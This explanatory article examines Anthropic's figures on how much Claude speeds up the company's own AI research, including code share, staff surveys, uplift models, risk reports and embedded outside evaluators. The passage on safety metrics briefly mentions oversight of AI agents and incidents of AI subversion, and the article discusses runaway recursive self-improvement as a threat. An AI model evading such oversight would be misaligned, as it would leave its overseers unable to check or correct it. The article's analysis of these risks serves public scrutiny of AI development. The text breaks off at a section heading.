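# Anthropic's position on disclosing how far AI speeds up its own research

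## How much of Anthropic's code does AI write, and what does that figure tell us?

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of AI models. It is one of a small number of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Its staff use Claude to write software, run experiments and prepare training data, so each version helps build the next. Since 2025 Anthropic has published a growing number of figures on how much of this work Claude does, and it has asked for laws that would make frontier developers report on their models. The simplest figure is the percentage of Anthropic's code that Claude writes.

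Outsiders depend on Anthropic for numbers like this one. They can test a released model on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model gets an open-source codebase and a real bug report and has to produce a fix that passes the project's own tests. Within two years, models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly full marks. Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* argues that such results show a lot about what models can do but cannot show how much they speed up the development of new ones. The speed-up comes from internal use (a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones), and the developer holds the records of that use.

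AI R&D automation is the share of the work of building AI models that AI does. At its limit, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people directing each step. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point and that nobody should treat it as inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

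People who argue about how close AI R&D automation is often confuse three measures. Code share is the percentage of a company's new code that AI wrote. Uplift is how much more a person produces with AI than without it. Pace of progress is how fast a developer's models improve compared with an earlier period. A company can have a high code share and little uplift if the AI's code doesn't matter much. It can also have a large uplift and only a modest change in pace if its projects are limited by computing power rather than staff. Code share also differs from AI R&D automation itself. In September 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, but Anthropic said Claude led about a quarter of its model-building work, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

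### The forecast and the autumn of 2025

The code figure began as a forecast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about jobs at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, transcribed as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He was less definite about twelve months out, saying "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. Amodei added that a programmer would still have to specify what the program should do, settle the overall design, fit the code to other people's code and judge whether the design was secure. He thought people would become more productive while those tasks remained, but he expected AI to take them over eventually too.

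Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, and how badly his forecast missed depends on the answer. The Information took it as a claim about all code worldwide and, after six months had passed, asked Claude to grade it. Claude gave it an F, citing industry surveys that put AI's share at about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reaches production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but nobody seems to have argued that the worldwide figure was anywhere near 90%. The more charitable reading is that Amodei meant Anthropic's code.

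On that reading, Amodei was soon treating the forecast as fulfilled. In September 2025 he put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%", which left open whether it had reached the 90% he forecast. Then, in an interview with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

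Both remarks appear in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, in which the AI safety group examined the claim a little over seven months after the forecast. Redwood concluded that the claim was false in its ordinary sense, which it took to refer to merged code, meaning code added to a shared codebase where colleagues can use it or the company can deploy it. Redwood thought some teams had probably reached 90% of merged lines, but that they were a minority and the company-wide average was more like 50%. The share got closer to 90% only when the count included all code that was at all useful, such as a script that someone runs once and throws away.

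The 50% figure is Redwood Research's informed guess, based on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees rather than a count of lines. Numbers that Anthropic released later fit 50% better than 90%. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the model-evaluation group METR who was writing in a personal capacity, notes that lines of code per person at Anthropic in the last quarter of 2025 were 2.5 times the earlier baseline. If people kept writing as many lines themselves as before, AI wrote the remaining 1.5 out of every 2.5 lines, or 60%. For AI to have written 90%, people would have had to cut the amount they wrote themselves to a quarter of the old level. That may have happened on some teams, but it is a lot to assume of the whole company.

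Redwood Research was less bothered by the missed date than by how Amodei handled the claim. He half withdrew "absolutely true" a moment after saying it but didn't clearly correct the record, and journalists understandably reported the first statement. The group guessed that a reasonable version of the forecast would come true nine to fifteen months after March 2025. It also asked Anthropic, if the company thought the number important, to publish it somewhere more careful than an interview, such as a system card (the document a developer publishes with a model, giving its test results and known risks), and to explain what the number measures.

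### June 2026: more than 80% of merged code

Anthropic met much of that request in *When AI builds itself*. It reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool in which Claude edits and runs code itself instead of suggesting snippets for a person to paste.

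Company leaders had been saying "90% or more", and Anthropic reconciles the two figures in a footnote. The leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because the tracing has gaps and the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated code that no person typed either. Redwood Research had drawn roughly the same distinction the previous autumn, between merged code and all useful code. The distinction also leaves the forecast unresolved. Fourteen months on, the stricter count was "more than 80%", which could be above or below 90%.

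The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives only the looser figure in its headline. The article's text also gives the stricter figure and explains that the looser one is the leaders' estimate and includes scripts and experimental code.

Anthropic published the volume of code its engineers merge as well as the share that AI writes. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude started running code, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

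### October 2026: the securities filing

The next figures came in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports the prospectus's claim that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes a new figure for volume from the amended prospectus of 2 November. Average daily code per engineer in the three months to 30 September 2026 was more than 45 times the daily average for 2024.

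A claim in a prospectus deserves more trust than one in a stage interview, since a company can face legal liability for material misstatements in a prospectus. But a prospectus is not an audit, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulator has judged the document's accuracy. Montoro adds that the 90% figure comes from internal records, and that Anthropic concedes in the filing that no third party has independently verified several of its operating metrics. The filing also doesn't define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole bundle of changes. The change from "more than 80%" in May to "over 90%" in September therefore can't be read as a rise of ten points, because the two figures may measure different things.

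The volume figures are harder to reconcile. They rose from 8 times the 2024 level to more than 45 times, an increase of over fivefold between one quarter and the next. The previous quarterly figures were 2.5, 5.8 and 8, and when Kwa extended the trend in July, he got a little over 10 for the end of June. Output may have risen that sharply over the summer, as newer models ran longer and in larger numbers. Or the method of counting may have changed, since the June figure was for lines *merged* and the October figure was for code *contributed*. The wording allows either explanation, or a mixture.

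Anthropic now offers investors the 45-fold figure as proof that Claude amplifies its employees' work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads "closing the loop", the company's phrase for Claude helping to build the next Claude, as recursive self-improvement and as the core of the business plan. A company with that plan has a reason to prefer the measure that gives the largest number. That isn't evidence that the number is wrong, but it makes the missing definitions matter more.

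### What the added lines are worth

Suppose every one of these figures is exact. What follows about the speed of the work?

If a team writes 100 lines of code a day by hand and AI adds another 900, AI writes 90% of the team's code and the line count rises tenfold. The increase in useful code depends on how useful those 900 lines are.

| Worth of an AI-written line, against a hand-written one | Useful output per day, in hand-written lines | Increase |
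|---|---|---|
| The same | 1,000 | 10 times |
| About 55% (the AI is wordier) | 592 | 5.9 times |
| 20% | 280 | 2.8 times |
| 5% | 145 | 1.45 times |
| Nothing | 100 | None |

The code share is 90% in every row.

The middle rows use values that Kwa considers for Anthropic. The value for wordiness comes from an early 2025 METR trial that randomly assigned whether open-source developers could use AI on a given task. With AI, they added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough middle value, though the sample was small and the models were much older. The 20% and 5% are for code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a rework of a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

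One reader of the Redwood Research post disputed its guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI did write 90% of the code. The post's reasoning was that AI makes low-value code very easy to produce. The reader expected at least a fourfold gain, arguing that merged code has to satisfy a responsible developer, so the gain could be as small as the post guessed only if the quality of Anthropic's codebase had fallen sharply. The need to satisfy a developer is some reason to think the code isn't sloppy, but less reason to think anyone much needed it. Still, code that people would never have written isn't always trivial. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

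Anthropic acknowledged in June that lines of code are "an imperfect measure" because they capture quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It still treats the figure as a sign of acceleration, arguing that staff have no reason to pad their code because it doesn't reward them for line counts.

Kwa made the most careful public attempt to estimate uplift from lines of code. In the simplest version of his model, uplift equals M^β, where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of working time spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8, so the increase in code output overstates uplift by a factor of about 2.8. This version assumes that a new line is worth as much as an old one and that AI helps only with coding.

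At eightfold code output, the estimated uplift hardly depends on whether extra code can substitute for the rest of a researcher's job. If code is of little use without more thinking, researchers would move hours away from coding, so they could only have reached eight times the code by writing it about 23 times faster, and the freed hours bring uplift to 2.75. If code substitutes well for other work, researchers would spend more of their time coding, a speed-up of about 5 times would be enough to explain the output, and uplift comes to 2.9. Kwa then lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 by assuming that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, and shows that wordiness in the code could bring it down to around 2. He settles on "probably over 2×", with 2.5 as a central guess, and notes that others at METR disagree. Anthropic's own research staff had guessed higher, at around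 4, in a poll that March.

That stability holds only for numbers near 8. With October's figure of 45, the same equations and pair of assumptions give an uplift of about 3.7 in one case and about 12 in the other, before any discount for wordy or barely useful code, so the larger figure constrains uplift much less. AI's share of the code, meanwhile, can barely rise further. If engineers typed exactly as much as they did in 2024, an eightfold output would mean a share of 88% and a 45-fold output a share of 98%.

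The pace of research is even harder to infer from the share of code AI writes, because building models takes computing power as well as people. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, under which an uplift of 2.8, with no extra computing power, makes research and development as a whole about 1.8 times as fast. Human review of all the new code has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company treats pace as a separate matter in its amended filing. Europa Press reports that Anthropic warns in the filing that it could imminently meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, based on internal estimates and its expectations of future models. Anthropic adds that the data it uses to judge pace arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it has happened.

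## What do Anthropic's studies of its own staff show about research speed?

Line counts don't measure how long the same work would have taken without Claude. The people who do the work have some idea, so Anthropic has asked them several times, with varying care.

### The 2025 staff study

The most detailed study is *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, published in December 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also ran an automated analysis of 200,000 transcripts of staff Claude Code sessions from February and August. At the time of the survey, its best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, several generations behind the ones its staff used in 2026.

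On average, respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and getting 50% more done because of it, up from 20%. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, including interactive dashboards, documentation and small tools. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. In the interviews, engineers said they handed over tasks that were dull or easy to check and kept design decisions for themselves.

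The transcripts are consistent with this. Claude's longest run of actions without human input averaged 21 actions per session in August, up from 10 in February, while the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. But Anthropic's sampling captures changes in the mix of work, not the amount, so the transcripts can't confirm the 50% figure.

That figure depends heavily on who answered. Anthropic posted the survey in internal Slack channels, which drew 68 responses, and messaged another 207 people directly, of whom 64 replied. If those 64 gained 50% and the 143 who didn't reply gained 20%, the average across all 207 would be 29%, but the survey would still show 50%. Anthropic concedes that people with strong opinions of Claude may have been more likely to respond. Some of those opinions may have been negative, so the figure could be too low, but an overestimate seems more likely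 because the respondents work for the company that makes Claude.

Faulty memory mostly affects the comparison with the year before. Someone impressed by today's tools may remember last year's tools as worse than they were, so the rise from 20% to 50% would overstate the growth even if the 50% were right.

Self-reporting also distorts the results. The first item on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the respondent's name, so employees were rating their employer's product without anonymity, which may have pushed their answers up. They then chose their productivity gain from bands 20 points wide, with a top band of "more than 100%". The 14% of respondents who chose the top band could have slightly more than doubled their output or multiplied it by ten, so the bands may have hidden some very large gains.

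The value of the added output is also uncertain, because a good part of the 50% gain came from extra tasks that nobody had thought worth the effort without Claude. If Claude assists 59% of the work and 27% of that is extra, about 16% of all work is extra. For someone whose output has risen from 1 to 1.5, that 16% comes to 0.24, or nearly half the gain. Multiplying averages like this is crude, and the extra work surely had some value. Anthropic cites a 67% rise in merged pull requests (bundles of code changes that enter the shared codebase) per engineer per day as rough corroboration, but this is also a count of output and doesn't distinguish the extra tasks from the important ones.

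### The March 2026 poll

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams about Mythos Preview, a model that it had not released to the public. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The estimate was therefore meant to exclude work, such as dashboards, that they would not have done without AI. The poll and the 2025 survey differ in population, question and model, so the change from 1.5 times to 4 times is not a growth rate.

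In April, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that the poll result was "consistent with our own internal experience of the model". By June, it expected that the true uplift in March had been "somewhat lower", since many respondents might not have thought hard about the question or their own biases. The company still considered it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

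One reason for Anthropic's caution was METR's finding that developers are bad at this kind of estimate. In METR's early-2025 trial, which also supplied Kwa's figure for wordy code, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it was saving them roughly a fifth of their time. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers made the same proportional error, their estimate of 4 would fall to about 2.7, close to the 2.5 that Kwa reached from lines of code. However, the error may not carry over to different people using far better models.

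In a February 2026 update to the trial, METR estimated that ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and the estimated speedups probably too low, because many developers now refuse to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, which would have shown a large gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the data less reliable.

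The best experimental evidence now understates uplift, while self-reports probably overstate it. For its May 2026 survey, METR questioned 349 technical workers, mostly outside the AI companies, and tried to separate speed from value. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value is how much more useful the person's work has become. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week has gained a lot of speed but perhaps very little value. The median reported gain in speed was 3 times, while the median gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three differently worded questions.

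METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys have been thinking about speed. The condition in the March poll should have limited that problem, if respondents noticed it. In METR's own survey, only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and even the value figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

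Records of actual use have the same problem. In METR's February 2026 transcript analysis, a researcher had an AI model estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code sessions would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings for the seven METR staff involved ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which the researcher treated as a soft upper limit on true uplift.

The quality of Anthropic's surveys has been uneven too. Those in the system cards for two earlier models had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR's May 2026 review of the company's February risk report criticised that report's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR advised asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers, who may judge their staff's gains more soberly than the staff do.

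### Can Claude choose what to do next?

A researcher's output depends on choosing the right experiments as well as running them quickly. Claude is already very good at running them. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Mythos Preview made the code run 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. In June, Anthropic published a test of the ability to choose experiments.

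Anthropic used real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each, it found a moment when the researcher started on what turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

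The 64% comes only from moments when the researcher is known to have gone wrong, so it doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' ideas won only about 20% of the time. This is some reassurance that the judge wasn't simply favouring Claude. If both sets are typical of their kind, Mythos Preview would match the researchers overall only if they went wrong in about 68% of their decisions, which seems unlikely.

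The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since the models were tested on the same 129 moments. Each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to compare the known result of the researcher's choice with a guess about the alternative.

### From uplift to pace

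Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for coding and five for everything else. If Claude makes the coding four times as fast, the coding takes 1.25 weeks and the whole project takes 6.25 weeks, which is 1.6 times as fast overall.

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If the work that takes up a share *p* of the time is done *s* times faster, the whole project goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here that is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6. Even if the coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast, because the other five weeks would remain. To make the whole project four times faster, Claude would have to speed up more than three quarters of the work.

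A researcher could therefore answer "four times" in a survey, thinking of the tasks that Claude helps with, and still finish projects only 1.6 times as fast. The law assumes that the structure of the project stays the same, and people can do better by redesigning their work around the tasks that have become faster. Anthropic cites the law in its June article and reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

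Computing power also limits the pace of progress, and some of the improvement in AI comes from larger training runs, regardless of what researchers do. In April 2026 there was a dispute over how much this matters.

### The dispute over a fourfold uplift

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold. In the Mythos Preview system card, the company reported the fourfold estimate and argued that the threshold was still far off. Doubling overall progress would take "uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", which literally means about fortyfold.

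Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed both numbers. Redwood measures uplift by how much faster everyone at Anthropic would have to work without AI, at everything including meetings, for the company to be as happy as it is with AI. This is a more demanding measure than how much slower today's tasks would go without AI, since people would choose different tasks without it. It also differs from hiring four times as many people, which is worth less than having the same people work four times as fast. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift by its measure was about 1.55x. If it came to believe the true figure was 4x, it would move its median forecast for AI that can take over coding from four years away to about 1.3.

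Redwood Research then set out how it gets from uplift to pace:

1. The speed of research equals labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times, as fast.
2. Research produces only about two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs produce the rest. Overall progress therefore speeds up by ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times.
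3. For overall progress to double, research has to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 5.3.

Anthropic didn't publish an equivalent calculation. It cited the size of the observed uplift and the tenfold gap as its premises, but didn't explain how it had derived the gap. It also argued that even if AI had caused the recent rise in the capability trend, earlier models would have been responsible, not the one under assessment. Redwood Research thought this was backwards, because if weaker models had sped up progress that much, a stronger one should speed it up more.

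The answer is very sensitive to the first of Redwood Research's premises, and the group admits it is unsure of the exponents. It considers 0.7 and 0.3 for labour somewhat plausible as well. Its equations then give the following:

| Exponent on labour | Pace if uplift is 1.55 | Pace if uplift is 4 | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.24 times | 2.09 times | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 times | 1.76 times | 5.3 |
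| 0.3 | 1.09 times | 1.34 times | 21 |

With the highest exponent, a true fourfold uplift would already have crossed Anthropic's threshold. A requirement of 40 implies an exponent of about 0.25, lower than any Redwood Research considered. Anthropic's claim looks more reasonable if the uplift it had in mind was about 1.5. Ten times that is 15, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.34. But then Anthropic shouldn't have described a poll result of 4 as consistent with its experience. Redwood Research also considered it possible that the poll mostly measured mood, and that Anthropic meant the poll result would have to reach 40. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let a third party review it.

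### The August 2026 risk report

Four months later, Anthropic was less sure how far it was from the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition of a periodic assessment of the overall risk from its models, including those it uses internally, devotes a whole part to the subject and covers the period up to 15 July. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). It rated the overall risk from automated research as low, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported, but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Once models score near the top of a test, it can no longer measure their improvement.

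According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold in Anthropic's policy is met if progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. Research could therefore go twice as fast as it would without AI today and still fall short of the threshold. If AI research has become harder, so that staff without AI would now progress at 80% of the earlier rate, an AI that made them 2.2 times as fast would bring the pace to only 1.76 times that rate.

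Anthropic regards a doubling as a possible early warning of a much larger danger, in which progress feeds on itself until a single year brings the equivalent of at least a thousandfold scale-up. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes these passages and describes some of the evidence behind the company's judgment. On Anthropic's capability index, its Opus models were on the existing trend line and Mythos was several months ahead of it, but the company didn't think AI had caused that jump. Anthropic also tested whether models could diagnose problems that its staff had already solved, leaving out those that Mythos Preview handled reliably. An unreleased internal model diagnosed 62.8% of the remaining problems, below the 85% that Anthropic associates with a model able to replace its research staff. Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile so little acceleration in the index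 with the AI progress he was seeing.

The public wording also made the threshold seem further away than it was by Anthropic's own numbers. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version of the report was just below 2. METR, which read that version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

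## How far can outsiders check Anthropic's figures?

METR could object to the wording of the August report because Anthropic had shown it the private version. Other outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, proposes three measurements: the share of AI R&D that AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a developer divides up its computing power. It gives Anthropic's current figures and explains the methods so that other frontier developers can do the same.

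### Claude's ratings of its own work

The R&D Automation Index measures AI's share of the work. Anthropic builds it in four steps:

1. It samples about 15,000 tasks from its internal records.
2. It groups them into a tree, with narrow jobs under broader kinds of work.
3. Claude rates AI's part in the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI to full autonomy, and its levels include "collaborates" and, higher up, "leads".
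4. Anthropic adds up how much of the work falls at each level.

In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's R&D work, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or above, but EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reports that none was fully autonomous. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that an AI that leads makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take.

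The sample is so large that even if only 1,000 of the tasks came from August, the margin of error on the 26% would be under three points. The accuracy of the ratings matters far more. If Claude wrongly rated one in ten "collaborates" tasks as "leads", the true share would be about 19%.

An error like that probably doesn't explain the rise since February. If Anthropic used the same model and instructions for both months, a rater that generous should have found plenty of AI-led work in February too, unless Claude was hardly collaborating on anything then. A bias that grew over the period is harder to rule out. By August Claude was working alone for longer and leaving longer logs. Internal records show in detail what an agent did, but not what a researcher worked out before instructing it, so the rater could credit Claude with decisions a person had already made. People could test for this by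 rating a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these measurements.

The result also depends on how much each task counts. Claude leads 26% of the tasks if all tasks count equally. But if the tasks it leads take an hour each and the rest take four, it leads 8% of the hours.

### Computing power and the missing measures

For oversight, Anthropic reports on how well people can monitor and intervene in what AI agents do on its systems.

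It chose computing power partly because, in words Wheatley quotes, computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The total is easier to verify than how a company divides it. Outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from its chips and electricity supply, but they can't tell a safety experiment from any other. The share that goes to safety also depends on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could reasonably count that training as either safety or product work.

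Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, had proposed a longer list of metrics that March. It overlaps with Anthropic's set as follows:

| Anthropic's measurement | Closest metrics in Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|
| AI's share of AI R&D | How researchers spend their time; use of AI in high-stakes decisions |
| Oversight of agents | Retrospective checks on how well oversight worked; incidents of AI subversion; lists of what AI has permission to do |
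| Division of computing power | Distribution of computing power |
| None | Number of researchers; capital share of research spending; randomised trials comparing people and AI |

Anthropic publishes staff surveys and test results elsewhere, and these are also on the list. The most useful addition would be capital share, the fraction of the research budget spent on things like computing rather than on people. If AI is replacing researchers' labour, that share should rise. The figure would come from the company's accounts, so it wouldn't depend on a model's ratings. The share could also rise because chips got more expensive, which is one reason Chan and colleagues recommend reading several metrics together.

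The paper also warns that AI could speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, since safety is harder to measure. None of Anthropic's three measurements shows how much faster either kind of work is going. But Anthropic has been more open about computing power than the paper proposes. The paper suggests that governments collect this metric confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals, while Anthropic has published how it divides its own computing power.

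### Evaluators inside the company

Five days before the measurements came out, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to hosting embedded evaluators. These outside assessors would have ongoing, employee-like access to the company's staff, systems and data. They would verify that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator and compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

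In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

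METR's record is some evidence of its independence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion had it relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, some of it from METR's own tests. An evaluator eager to please would not have written that. But METR has less authority than a bank supervisor, whom a bank can't dismiss, because Anthropic volunteered for this arrangement and could end it.

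On 18 September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. It conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits when companies like Anthropic do well. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

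The same update announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Two press accounts of the terms are both right, though they sound contradictory. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto from the company. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can still require confidential material to be redacted before publication. METR's next report showed how much the power to require redactions differs from a veto.

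### METR's estimate of the pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. The work began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's commitment, and ran for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa.

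Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Unlike OpenAI's September post on its own research acceleration, this assessment came from outside the company being assessed.

Readers can follow only the part of the case that uses Anthropic's capability index, which is adapted from an Epoch AI index and combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these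 versions fit the data about equally well.

The figure falls to 1.4 when all developers' models are included. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress at the time, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 would be the misleading figure.

Outsiders couldn't have produced the 1.9 estimate, because it includes unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate. The newer internal models make that explanation much less plausible. They also raised the estimate to 1.9 from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published in an earlier system card.

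METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but this is the least certain of its main figures. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, but the effects of hiring, better methods and AI still have to be separated. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, the staff didn't agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

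A jump of this size has also happened before with little help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best score on its index to April 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code. That acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. METR's comparison period begins at about the same time, so the recent acceleration adds to an already fast rate. But the 2024 jump shows that new training methods can nearly double the pace without AI doing the research.

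This need not contradict Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. The August report covered the period up to mid-July, while METR's figure of 1.9 was for October. METR's figure also includes every cause of faster progress, whereas Anthropic's statement was only about AI. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7.

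METR still objected to the August wording. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic also conceded in the private version that it might plausibly have exceeded 2 already.

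### The redactions

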